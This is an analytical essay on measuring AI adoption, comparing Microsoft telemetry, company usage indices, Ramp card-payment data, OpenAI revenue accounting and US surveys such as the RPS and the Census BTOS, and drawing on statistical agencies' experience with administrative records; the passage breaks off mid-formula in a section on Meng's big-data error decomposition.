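Microsoft's estimates look low against other evidence. There are roughly 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64, so 18.8% is about a billion users. Google alone reports over 900 million monthly users of the Gemini app. Either nearly everyone who uses AI uses Gemini, or Google's count includes many duplicate accounts and people outside the age range, or Microsoft's estimate is too low. In the United States, the RPS found that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for work in the second quarter. About seven in ten working-age Americans have jobs, so work users alone would make up around 32% of the age group. If Microsoft's figure of 33.0% were right, students and people who use AI only at home would add almost nothing to that share.

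### Where Windows data are thin

Microsoft observes Windows users and assumes that everyone else behaves like them. In a rich country, the estimate is too low if unobserved groups such as Mac users use AI more than Windows users do, which seems plausible for software developers. In a country where most people have only a phone, the estimate is probably too high, because the minority with a computer tend to be richer and better educated than those without one.

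Microsoft's measure also counts people as non-users if they use only tools missing from its list of 19. The list includes DeepSeek, ERNIE Bot and Tongyi Qianwen from China, and Alice and GigaChat from Russia, but not Doubao, the ByteDance chatbot that is among the most popular in China. It includes Google Gemini but not Google's AI Mode. The measure can therefore miss growth when a new product attracts people who had never used AI.

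Misra and colleagues warn that their telemetry is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* lists all three countries, along with Cuba and Belarus, as the places where DeepSeek is strongest. So the data are most limited in some of the countries whose markets differ most from the American one. The first edition's rates for Russia (7.6%) and Iran (9.6%) could reflect low use, poor coverage or both, and Microsoft's data can't show which.

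For countries with too little data, Microsoft substitutes a regional average, which can produce strange results when used in other calculations. Burundi gets the East African figure of 6.4%. When Misra and colleagues divide this by the small share of Burundians who have internet access, 55% of the country's internet users appear to use AI, a higher share than in France or Norway. The calculation combines a numerator for the whole region with a denominator for one of its least connected countries.

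### Per-capita ratios and the gap between rich and poor countries

Anthropic and Google use simpler country measures, built from their own logs. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means use is in proportion to population, and a country with 0.5% of the working-age population and 2% of the use scores 4. Like any measure built from usage shares, the index can't show how fast AI is spreading.

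The index also measures how much people use Claude, so a few heavy users can raise it as much as many light ones. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at about 4.6 and India at 0.27, a 17-fold difference. Microsoft's first estimates, from around the same time, were that 58.6% of working-age people in Singapore and 14.2% in India used AI, a fourfold difference. Both sets of figures could be right if AI users in Singapore have more conversations each than those in India, or if a larger share of them choose Claude.

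An index based on one company's product is biased when the company's popularity differs between countries. Suppose people in two countries use AI equally, but Google has 80% of the market in one and 40% in the other. Google would record twice as much use per person in the first. ATLAS therefore corrects for Google's market share, and dividing by it would make these two countries equal again. This works only if the figure used is Google's share of AI use. Its share of web searches, for instance, could be a poor guide in a country where most people search with Google but chat with ChatGPT.

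Companies commonly infer a user's country from the connection's internet address, which can be wrong. Someone in a country where Claude isn't available may reach it through a virtual private network, and the log will then record the country of that network's server. An employer may also route its staff's traffic through an office abroad. These errors can greatly distort the figures for small countries while barely affecting those for large ones. Singapore has roughly 4 million working-age people and China nearly a billion, so if one in a thousand working-age people in China connected through Singapore, they would add about a million users there. This could explain some of the high scores of small, well-connected economies, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

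All of the measures show that people in rich countries use AI more. Misra and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.83 between adoption and income per person. Part of that correlation comes from the method itself, because the device term raises the estimates for countries with more computers, and richer countries have more of them.

Microsoft describes a widening divide between the Global North and South. The difference in adoption grew from 9.8 percentage points in the first half of 2025 to 12.6 in the second quarter of 2026, but the ratio hardly changed, from 1.75 to 1.78. In the latest quarter, use grew by about 5% in both, slightly faster in the South. If adoption follows the usual pattern of slow, then fast, then slow growth, the gap in points will widen for a while even if poorer countries are following the same path a few years behind.

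Misra and colleagues also argue that the main obstacle in poor countries is internet access rather than lack of interest. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, out of the 111 with their own estimates, only 9% of working-age people used AI, against 17% across all 111. Among people with internet access, however, the average was 23% in those 15 economies and 20% in the others. This fits their argument, but the first people to get online in a poor country are likely to be its most educated and urban, and those who follow may be less interested. The 23% is also affected by every error in the device and mobile adjustments, which are largest in these countries, and dividing by a low rate of internet access magnifies those errors. It's reasonable to conclude that access matters a great deal, but not that extending it would bring adoption to 23%.

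### What card payments record

For businesses, payments offer a more direct record. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software, publishes a monthly AI Index based on the spending of more than 85,000 US businesses. A business counts as an adopter in any month it pays for an AI product. Ramp identifies these payments from merchant names and line items on receipts and invoices.

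In September 2026, 55.9% of the businesses paid for AI, up 12.1 percentage points from a year earlier. The rate was 79.9% in the information sector and 33.0% in accommodation and food. It was 65.7% among large businesses and 50.0% among small ones.

All of these businesses are Ramp customers, and firms that choose a newer financial software company may be quicker to buy other new technology. Ramp doesn't mention, in describing its method, any reweighting to match the national mix of businesses, and reweighting by sector probably wouldn't be enough. Using its broader question, the Census Bureau found that 17% of US businesses used AI in late 2025, about half the rate Ramp reports even in accommodation and food. Growth over the ten months between the two figures explains some of that difference, but Ramp's restaurants and hotels probably also differ from restaurants and hotels in general.

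Payment data can also miss use. Ramp expects its figures to be too low because employees use free tools and personal accounts. AI bundled with an office suite may not show up as a separate purchase either. Payment data can overstate use too, because a firm with 500 employees counts as an adopter even if it pays for one subscription that nobody uses.

The group of businesses Ramp covers also changes, growing from more than 70,000 in the summer to more than 85,000 by October. If 56% of the original 70,000 paid for AI and 50% of 15,000 newcomers did, the overall rate would fall to 54.9% without any firm cancelling a subscription. This makes small monthly changes hard to interpret. TechInformed gives Ramp's July figure as 56%, so the index has been flat since then, which could mean that adoption has paused or that the newcomers use less AI.

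A change of method had a larger effect. In May, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported Ramp's finding that 34.4% of businesses paid Anthropic in April and 32.3% paid OpenAI. Ramp then revised its tracking to capture more enterprise spending. Its announcement, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*, reported Anthropic up 2.5 points to 41% and OpenAI down 0.1 points to 39.5%. Those changes imply that Anthropic had 38.5% and OpenAI 39.6% the month before. If that month was April, as Ramp's monthly schedule suggests, the revised method puts OpenAI ahead in April, reversing the result Axios reported.

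Ramp now focuses more on spending per employee because, it says, the share of businesses using AI is "rapidly approaching 100%". Its own index is well below that, but spending does show differences that the adoption rate misses, since the rate counts each paying firm once, however much it spends. Among firms that pay for AI, the median spent $15.70 per employee per month in September, while the median within the top 1% spent $9,567.53.

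### OpenAI's revenue, before and after the restatement

Revenue covers an AI company's paying customers everywhere, including large firms that don't use Ramp, but it also depends on accounting choices unrelated to use. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) had reached about $70 billion. In October, Axios reported in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* that this figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Under OpenAI's usual accounting method, the figure was about $50 billion.

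When a customer buys access to an OpenAI model from a cloud company, the cloud company keeps part of the payment. Gross revenue includes the full payment, while net revenue includes only OpenAI's share. If that share were a fifth, $25 billion of partner sales would count as $25 billion gross and $5 billion net. Adding $45 billion of direct sales would give the two totals, $70 billion gross and $50 billion net. This breakdown is hypothetical, and others fit equally well. If OpenAI's share were half, for example, partner sales would be $40 billion and direct sales $30 billion.

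Whether a company reports net or gross revenue doesn't change how much its customers use AI, but a forecaster who took a net figure for one month and a gross figure for the next would record 40% growth that never happened. Comparing OpenAI's net revenue with Anthropic's gross revenue similarly makes Anthropic look relatively larger. Gross revenue is better for estimating use because it's closer to what customers spent, but adding up the gross revenue of AI companies and cloud companies would count the same payment twice.

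### When prices fall faster than use grows

Even perfectly consistent revenue figures measure use multiplied by price, and the price has been falling quickly. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company whose revenue stayed flat for a year would be supplying 13 times as much AI of constant quality, and one whose revenue tripled would be supplying 39 times as much.

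However, many customers move to a better model when one comes out, and may pay as much per token as before. A customer who always pays the same price per token gets only three times the tokens for three times the spending. So a tripling of revenue could mean anything from a 3-fold to a 39-fold increase in use, depending on how much customers use falling prices to buy better models rather than to pay less for the same quality.

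The rate of decline also varies with the test. In one of Epoch AI's examples, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas a fall of 13-fold a year would come to about 47-fold over 18 months. An analyst who used the wrong rate to convert revenue into usage could be off by a factor of 16.

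In Ramp's data, AI spending and use diverged within a month. Some of its customers connect their AI provider accounts to a Ramp product that records both tokens and dollars. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, 2026, their token spending rose by 8.9% and their token volume by 37.1%, so spending alone would have understated the growth in volume by about three-quarters. The average cost of a token fell by about a fifth, though some of that fall may come from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. These firms aren't representative even of Ramp's customers.

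Token counts are also an imperfect measure of use, because they include failed attempts. An agent that fails at a job twice before succeeding can use three times as many tokens as one that succeeds the first time, even though both deliver the same work.

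## What surveys of people and firms find

Payment records and token counts measure customers' AI purchases, but not the share of people or firms that use AI. A survey can estimate that share because it starts from a defined population, such as all employed adults, and includes people who have never opened a chatbot. It can also cover every product at once and ask about plans. But its results depend on who responds and what they are willing to admit.

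### Who answers

The RPS draws its respondents from the online panel of Qualtrics, a survey company, which has about 15 million members. As Bick and colleagues acknowledge, the panel isn't a random sample of Americans. They set quotas for age, sex, education, income and other characteristics so that each wave resembles the country, then weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly government survey on which they modelled the RPS. This weighting, called raking, adjusts the weights to match the CPS on one characteristic, then on the next, and repeats until all of them match at once.

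Raking corrects the mix of groups in a sample, but not differences within a group between people who take the survey and people who don't. Suppose half of American graduates use AI, but 60% of graduates who fill in paid online surveys do. Raking would give graduates their correct share of the sample and leave the 60% unchanged. Bick and colleagues looked for this kind of error by comparing the RPS with other surveys on outcomes their quotas didn't target. The RPS closely matches government surveys on earnings, job tenure and working from home. Its rate of ChatGPT use also matches a 2024 survey that recruited people at randomly chosen addresses and included some without internet access.

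Later estimates agree less closely. Goldschlag cites a Pew Research estimate that 21% of workers used AI at work in 2025, while the RPS found between 33% and 41% that year. Pew counts workers who say at least some of their work is done with AI, which probably leaves out light users. Another academic survey, which also used a commercial panel, found 36% in December 2025.

A probability panel reduces self-selection because people can't volunteer to join. Ipsos, a polling company, recruits its KnowledgePanel by inviting people who live at randomly chosen home addresses. They can still decline, so Ipsos also weights its results to the CPS. For a survey commissioned by Epoch AI in July 2026, Ipsos (2026) questioned 1,747 adults, of whom 1,103 had jobs and gave usable answers. This sample is small, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for all 1,103 workers and about 7 points for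 a task that only 200 of them do.

The main survey of firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses with employees and splits them into six panels of about 200,000, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026). It surveys a different panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year.

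Only 10% to 15% of firms respond, which could bias the results if firms that use AI are more or less likely to respond than other firms. If they were one and a half times as likely, a measured adoption rate of 25% would correspond to a true rate of 18%. The Bureau can weight for known differences such as size and sector, but it can't observe AI use among firms that never respond.

Some firms that do reply don't know whether they use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by Federal Reserve Board economist Allen (2026), puts them at 10% to 11% of respondents in late 2025. They seem to be counted as non-users in the published rate. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, reports that 27.6% of health care businesses answered yes in early October 2026 and 63.0% answered no. Leaving out the remaining 9.4% would raise the sector's rate to 30.5%.

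Each BTOS round gets about 20,000 responses, but only about 440 come from firms with at least 250 employees, so chance can put the estimated rate for these firms 4 or 5 percentage points too high or too low. The Census Bureau withholds about 28% of state-level figures to protect confidentiality.

People may also have become more willing to say they use AI. Allen suggests that workers and firms may have under-reported their use at first, when companies were worried about security, and that executives may now feel pressure to say they use it. If so, some of the growth in AI use that surveys show since 2023 comes from changes in reporting rather than in actual use, though nobody has measured how much.

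### Why US estimates range from 10% to 78%

The table lists US estimates from September 2025 onwards and includes two surveys not mentioned earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked company executives about AI in its November 2025 Survey of Business Uncertainty. Epoch AI published its July results in *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026).

| Source | Date | Who is counted | What counts as use | Estimate |
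|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Q1 2026 | People aged 15 to 64 | Visits to AI services, adjusted for phones | 31.3% |
| RPS | May 2026 | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for any purpose | 62% |
| RPS | Q2 2026 | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45.2% |
| RPS | November 2025 | Employed adults aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job in the past week | 35.2% |
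| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | AI at work at least a few times a week | 32% |
| Census Bureau worker survey | March 2026 | Workers | Any AI use at work | 55% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | July 2026 | Employed adults | AI does a task once given to a colleague or contractor | 20% |
| BTOS, first wording | September 2025 | Businesses with employees | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | 10% |
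| BTOS, second wording | December 2025 to May 2026 | Businesses with employees | AI in any business function, past two weeks | 17–20% |
| BTOS, third wording | Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | Businesses with employees | "Super Intelligence" in any business function, past two weeks | 25.0% |
| Executives' survey | November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employment | Text generation with language models | 54% |
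| Executives' survey | November 2025 | Firms, weighted by employment | Any of seven technologies, including robotics | 78% |
| Ramp | September 2026 | Ramp's business customers | Paid for an AI product that month | 55.9% |

Microsoft's estimate and the RPS cover almost the same population, but the RPS figure is about twice as high. Including 15- to 17-year-olds can't explain the gap. The period over which use is counted probably can't either, because most people who call themselves users are active in any given week. In November 2025, 40.7% of workers in the RPS said they used generative AI for their job, and 35.2% had done so in the past week. The RPS panel may attract keen users of technology, but this would have to make the RPS figure nearly twice the true rate to explain the whole gap. Microsoft's estimate probably contains more of the error, because its adjustment for phone use is rough.

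The period matters more in Gallup's figures because its answers include very occasional use. According to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), the options run from "daily" to "less than once a year" and "never". Someone who tried a chatbot twice last winter has to remember it and decide whether twice is "a few times". Gallup surveyed 23,717 workers in the first quarter, which keeps sampling error under one percentage point but doesn't correct for faulty memory.

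Epoch AI's 20% leaves out anyone who uses AI every day for tasks they would otherwise have done themselves, so it isn't an adoption rate for work in general. Epoch AI also asked about ten common tasks. Depending on the task, between 25% and 57% of the people who do it use AI for it. Epoch AI hasn't published the share of workers who use AI for at least one of them, which would be the figure to compare with the RPS.

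The 78% from executives differs from the BTOS rate in several ways. It includes robotics and other technologies, and counting only text generation lowers it to 54%. The Atlanta Fed also weights each firm by its number of employees, so the 78% at the top of Goldschlag's range for businesses estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Counting every responding firm equally gives 69.4%, but that isn't representative of businesses either, because only 38% of the respondents have fewer than 50 employees, compared with 95% of all firms.

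Answers could also depend on who fills in the form. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) used the same survey together with others in the UK, Germany and Australia. They argue that senior executives are best placed to know what their firms use. An official questionnaire may go to a junior employee instead, but Goldschlag notes that researchers disagree about whether this makes the answers less accurate.

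A figure for one group of businesses can easily be mistaken for a figure for all of them. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) summarises Ramp's index as showing that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September, but this is true only of Ramp's customers. In the BTOS, fewer than a quarter of businesses used AI that month, whether or not they paid for it.

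### How 18% of firms can employ 30% of workers

Most firms are small, but most people work for large ones. Allen gives the shares of US firms and employment in four size classes. The table combines these shares with invented adoption rates close to those the Census Bureau found in early 2026.

| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI | Adopters per 1,000 firms | Their staff per 1,000 workers |
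|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95.0% | 26.6% | 17.5% | 166 | 47 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 25% | 7 | 19 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 30% | 5 | 29 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 3 | 208 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 18% | 181 | 303 |

About 18% of the firms use AI, and they employ about 30% of the workers. The three large adopters employ more than twice as many workers as the other 178 combined.

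The real figure is slightly higher than the one in the example. Census Bureau researchers found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The example treats all firms with at least 250 employees alike, but the very largest are more likely to use AI. In information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% of very large firms use it.

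In the RPS, 35.2% of workers had used AI for their job in a single week of November 2025. That is more than the 32% who work at adopting firms, even though not everyone at those firms uses AI. If two-thirds of the staff at adopting firms used it, they would make up 21% of all workers. The other AI users, 14% of all workers, would have to work for firms that didn't report any use, or in jobs outside the BTOS, such as government.

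Allen doubts that employees' use of AI without their employer's knowledge is still a major reason surveys differ, because executives report such high rates of adoption. But BTOS respondents report much lower rates. Some may not know what their colleagues use, and others may know but not count an employee's occasional questions to ChatGPT as use by the business. According to *Measuring Artificial Intelligence Use by Businesses*, by Dinlersoz, Foster and colleagues (2025), firms may report minor use of AI as "no use" or "unknown".

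### How the question changes the answer

The wording of the BTOS question also lowers its measured adoption rate. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), co-written by the economists who run the RPS, compares the American question with a European one. It starts from the puzzle that around 35% to 40% of US workers used AI on the job when only 5% to 7% of US firms seemed to. A second puzzle is that American firms appeared to use AI less than European firms, even though American workers used it more than European workers did.

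The BTOS originally asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. The European survey, which covers 32 countries, lists eight specific technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, and asks whether the firm uses any of them for any business purpose. In that survey, 35% of EU firms that use AI use it in marketing and sales, 31% in organising business processes, 23% in accounting and only 21% in production. An American firm that used AI only for advertising could therefore have answered no to the BTOS.

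In European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The economists applied the European relationship to the United States, where the BTOS found that about 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025. They estimated that 34% of US firms used it for any purpose, which would be among the highest rates in Europe and roughly level with the Netherlands.

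Reported AI use rose from 10% to 17% after the Census Bureau introduced a broader question on November 17, 2025. The St. Louis Fed's explanation implies a rise, but a much larger one. The European relationship predicted 45.4% by then, so the new wording closed only about a fifth of the gap between 10% and the predicted rate.

The economists suggest that firms recall uses when they see a list of eight technologies that they miss when asked a general question. Supplements to the BTOS with more detailed questions also find higher adoption rates. Leaving out firms with fewer than ten employees, as the European survey does, makes little difference.

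Alternatively, the European relationship may not hold in the United States. Dividing the old American rate by the new one suggests that nearly 60% of US firms that use AI use it in production, compared with 21% in the EU. American firms may differ this much, or they may have understood the old question more broadly than intended. For example, a consultancy that drafts reports with ChatGPT could reasonably say it uses AI in producing a service. Part of the 10% would then be use that the European survey puts under another heading, and multiplying by five would count it twice.

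The St. Louis Fed concludes that the gap between firm and worker surveys was "mostly illusory" and due to the narrow question. Allen thinks the biggest cause is that one kind of survey counts firms and the other counts people. The late 2025 figures support Allen's explanation. The old BTOS rate was 10% and the RPS rate was 41%, a gap of 31 points. Broadening the question added about 7 points and weighting by employment added another 14, which leaves about 10 points unexplained. Listing specific technologies, as the European question does, might raise the US rate further, and wording would then account for more of the gap, but no one has yet put that question to a sample of US firms.

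### Why the jump in the Census series isn't growth

The change in wording coincided with a government shutdown that interrupted the survey and its publication in autumn 2025, so about two months separate the last result under the old question from the first under the new one. Adoption had risen by 3.9 points over the year to September, or about a third of a point a month. Two more months at that pace would have added less than one point, so at least six of the seven points probably came from the new wording.

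The jump also varied by industry in a way that fits the change in the question. According to Allen, the rate rose by 159% in manufacturing, from about 5% to 12%, but by only 47% in professional services, from about 23% to 33%. A factory can use AI in its office without using it to make anything, while much of what a law or accounting firm produces is office work.

Joining the two series would make adoption appear to rise by almost 150%, from 10% in September 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Under the second wording alone, it rose by 42%, from 17.3% to 24.6%, over nearly eleven months. Multiplying the old series by 1.7 would make the national lines meet, but it would be wrong for individual industries, because the multiplier is about 2.6 for manufacturing and about 1.5 for professional services.

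The old wording also affected comparisons between firms, producing a U-shaped pattern in which the smallest and largest firms appeared to use AI most. Under the new wording, firms with one to four employees reported similar use to other firms with fewer than 20. The phrase "producing goods or services" may therefore have misled forecasters who took the old pattern as evidence that AI particularly suits tiny businesses.

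The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of businesses nationally used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. Use increased among firms with at least 20 employees but didn't change significantly among smaller ones. By the end of that period, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with around 14% in retail.

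The BTOS also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. The winter answers were a good guide. They implied a rate of 22%, and the actual rate was between 20.6% and 21.8% from mid-May to late July. The spring 2026 answers were slightly too low, since at most 23% of firms expected to use AI within six months and the rate had already reached 24.6% by early October.

The series now has a second break. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Since October 19, the BTOS has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", as the software developer Simon Willison reported in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The Bureau also changed its examples from technical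 terms such as natural language processing to uses such as forecasting and marketing.

So far, this change seems to have had much less effect. The rate was 24.6% in the last survey with the old term, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. It had been rising by about half a point per survey, so these two results are 0.9 and 0.6 points below trend. Sampling error alone is about 0.6 points either way. The unfamiliar name may also have lowered the rate while the clearer examples raised it. Giving random halves of a panel different versions of the question would have separated these effects.

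The RPS has asked the same question about work in every wave, which makes its trend easier to interpret. Bick and colleagues found that 31.0% of workers used generative AI for their job in the last quarter of 2024, and the rate has risen every quarter since, to 45.2%. Each wave includes about 3,500 workers, so the latest quarterly rise of 1.8 points could be due to chance, but the run of six consecutive rises almost certainly isn't.

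### What official surveys will add

None of these surveys shows how much firms spend on AI across the whole economy. The Census Bureau is due to ask about this spending, across a broad set of industries, in the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey. Part of the sample is individual business locations, so the results could also show where the spending happens. They will be slow to arrive, since in mid-2026 the survey's latest available data were for 2023.

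The Bureau of Labor Statistics plans to add a module on AI to its time-use survey in January 2027. Respondents to that survey report what they did during one day. If the module links AI to particular activities, it could help estimate the share of working time that AI assists, which a yes-or-no question can't measure. A one-day diary would also reduce recall error, though it would miss people who use AI only on other days.

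Other additions are still proposals. Goldschlag recommends adding an AI supplement to the CPS, which has a much larger sample than the RPS but no regular questions about AI use. He also wants the Census Bureau to ask about AI every year in its Annual Business Survey, which goes to at least 300,000 firms and has room for detailed questions. A bipartisan group of senators has asked the statistical agencies to find out how many hires, job postings and layoffs result directly from AI. Employers might be able to answer that now, but Goldschlag expects the question to become harder as firms reorganise around AI and can no longer separate its effects from those of other changes.

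Linking existing surveys to payroll records could avoid asking employers to make that judgement. The Census Bureau knows which BTOS respondents say they use AI, and it has state unemployment insurance records that show hiring and departures. Matching the two would show whether employment changes differently at firms that use AI, although firms that adopt it may have been growing faster anyway.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for an AI Workforce Research Hub to coordinate such work. As of June 2026, two bills in Congress had the same aim.

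## What statistical agencies have learned from records they did not design

States keep unemployment insurance records to tax payrolls, and hospitals keep registers to treat patients. Statisticians call such records administrative data and have spent decades learning what goes wrong when they turn them into statistics. An AI company's logs raise many of the same problems, because the company keeps them to run and improve a product, not to count the people who use AI.

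### From accounts to people

Zhang (2012), in *Topics of statistical theory for register‐based statistics and data integration*, divides the life of administrative data into two phases. In the first, an organisation collects records for its own purpose, and in the second, statisticians turn them into figures about a population they choose. Records that suit the organisation can still mislead the statisticians. For instance, a chatbot company can bill every subscriber correctly without knowing how many people use each subscription.

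In an earlier conference paper, *Topics of statistical theory for register-based statistics*, Zhang gives the example of a job register. Employers report events such as hirings and dismissals, but employment statistics count people. If an employer forgets to report a dismissal, the statistics may count a person without a job as employed. Late reports and corrections can take many years to dwindle to a negligible number. AI platforms have a similar problem because people open accounts but rarely close them. Counting only accounts that were active in the past week or month solves most of the problem, but leaves out occasional users.

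The table shows how the main errors apply to AI platforms. Several of the government examples come from a catalogue of errors that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) compiled.

| Error | Government records | AI platform | Effect on the count of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing units | Jobs too short for employers to report | People who use someone else's account | Too low |
| Surplus units | People who have left the country but are still registered | Accounts that software operates | Too high |
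| Duplicates | A patient who registers several times | One person with a work account and a personal one | Too high |
| Wrong concept | Doctors' lists that include short-term visitors, when the statistic is about residents | Any use in the past month, when the statistic is about regular use at work | Usually too high |
| Changed rules or software | An employer switches to a different payroll source | A new product moves use out of the recorded chats | A change that didn't happen |

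Suppose a company has 1,000 active accounts in a town. Software operates 30 of them, 150 people have two accounts each, and another 50 accounts have three users each. The other 620 accounts have one user each. The company then has 920 human users, so counting accounts overstates the number by about 9%. The count includes 180 surplus accounts but misses 100 people, so the errors partly cancel. But if the number of software accounts rises to 130 the next year and nothing else changes, the count will grow by 10% with no new human users.

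Adding up several companies' counts creates more duplicates, because someone who uses ChatGPT at home and Gemini at work appears in both. If the companies could match their users, statisticians could use the overlap to estimate how many people are missing from both lists, a method called dual system estimation. Suppose 500 people in a town use ChatGPT, 400 use Gemini and 200 use both. Half of the Gemini users are on ChatGPT's list. If that list also includes half of all AI users, the town has 1,000 AI users. The two lists contain 700 different people, which leaves 300 who use only other products.

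This relies on the same independence assumption as Microsoft's adjustment for phones. The estimated total will be too low if keen users try every chatbot, because the overlap will be large, and too high if most people pick one chatbot and stay with it. The ONS also notes that the method can't detect surplus records.

Large organisations are hard to classify as well as to count. Statistical agencies commonly give an enterprise one industry code even when its subsidiaries work in several industries. An AI company that labelled its business customers this way would count a supermarket chain's programmers as retail users.

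Changes in software can look like changes in behaviour. If a chatbot were updated to open a new conversation whenever the old one became too long, the number of conversations would rise even if people used it the same way.

### How the payroll survey gets corrected

Statistical agencies can tolerate flaws in fast data when they have better data to check them against. In benchmarking, they regularly correct a fast but partial series to match a slower, more complete one. The US payroll survey is a well-documented example, and *Sources of Error in Survey and Administrative Data* (Groen, 2012) describes how the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) benchmarks it.

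The survey covered about a third of the employment it aims to measure in 2009, and its first estimates come out about three weeks after the period they describe. Unemployment insurance records covered 98% of US employment in 2010, because the law requires employers to file them, but the figures take about seven months after the end of each quarter. The BLS therefore sets the survey's employment level for each March from the near-complete records, then uses the survey to carry it forward month by month:

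*E*ₜ = *E*ₜ₋₁ × (*y*ₜ / *y*ₜ₋₁) + *b*ₜ

Here *E*ₜ is estimated employment in month *t*. The two *y* terms are weighted employment in months *t* and *t* − 1 among businesses that responded in both. The last term, *b*ₜ, is a modelled allowance for jobs at newly opened businesses minus jobs lost at closed ones, which the survey can't capture in time. If March employment is 1,000,000, employment at the responding businesses grows by 0.5% and the allowance is 1,000 jobs, the estimate for April is 1,006,000.

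Each month's estimate builds on the one before, so small errors accumulate. If the survey overstated growth by 0.05% a month, nobody would notice in any single month, but the level would be 0.6% too high after a year. The next benchmark removes the error, and up to 21 months of earlier estimates are revised. In the period Groen covers, these revisions were typically 0.1% to 0.2% of total employment, though they reached 0.6% for March 2006 and −0.7% for March 2009. March 2009 fell during a deep recession, when a model based on past openings and closures was especially likely to fail.

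Groen also worked out why the two sources differ. The BLS draws its survey sample from the insurance records, so Groen could recalculate the survey's estimate using what the same businesses had reported for insurance. Between 2003 and 2007, incomplete coverage of new and closed businesses accounted for 59% of the gap in employment levels. Another 48% came from businesses giving different numbers to the two sources, and 10% came from sampling error. Nonresponse offset 17%. For month-to-month changes, these reporting differences accounted for 75% of the gap.

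Both reports ask for the number of people on the payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. But among businesses that described both reports in follow-up interviews, 48% used the wrong period in the insurance report and 15% did in the survey, so even the benchmark contains mistakes. In 59% of cases, different people prepared the two reports. The error rates among all employers are probably lower, since the BLS had chosen most of these businesses because their numbers disagreed.

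Such mistakes matter most when the true figure is changing quickly. A business that counts everyone who worked in December, instead of those on the payroll around the 12th, will include many people it hired for the holidays. The same mistake makes little difference in a quiet month. AI use has been growing fast, so small differences between companies' definitions could have large effects. If a platform's users increase by 5% a month, a count taken at the end of the month will be 5% higher than one taken at the start.

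There is no near-complete count of AI use to serve as a benchmark, because no law requires people or firms to report it. An analyst could adjust a usage index to match the RPS every quarter and rely on the logs only for the weeks in between, which would at least stop errors from accumulating. But the RPS has a margin of error of nearly 2 percentage points from sampling alone, or about 4% of its estimate, so it is a much less precise benchmark than records covering 98% of jobs. The index would also have to measure the same thing as the RPS, which a usage share does not.

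### What happened to ADP's jobs report

ADP, a payroll processor, uses its customers' records to estimate US private employment each month, and publishes the result shortly before the official estimate. It pays more than 25 million US workers, roughly a fifth of private-sector employees. Its records should be better for measuring employment than chatbot logs are for measuring AI adoption, because a payroll entry nearly always refers to one person in one job.

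Even so, ADP's estimates have sometimes been far from the official ones. For January 2022, ADP first reported a loss of 301,000 private-sector jobs, while the BLS first reported a gain of 444,000. ADP suspended the report that summer and relaunched it in August with the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. The old report used ADP's records in a model designed to predict the official figure. The new one estimates employment separately, although ADP still weights its customers to match the mix of businesses in the government's insurance records.

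The redesign made the series more useful as a check on the official figure. When a company fits its model to that figure, the two agree partly because of the fitting, and a disagreement may only mean that the model has failed. Similarly, if a company adjusted a usage index to match the RPS, the index might estimate the RPS's next result well, but it couldn't confirm that the RPS was right.

ADP's continued use of government weights also fits a warning from the AEA session that payroll and job-posting data over-represent larger and more digitised businesses. Goldschlag doubts that agencies need such data from private companies. He would add workers' occupations to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Census Bureau computes from millions of insurance records and publishes about three quarters late. The resulting data would arrive later than ADP's but be far more complete.

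### What 20 million users are worth

A government agency once asked the Harvard statistician Xiao-Li Meng whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives an exact expression for the error of any sample, random or not:

sample average − population average = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*) / *f*) × *σ*

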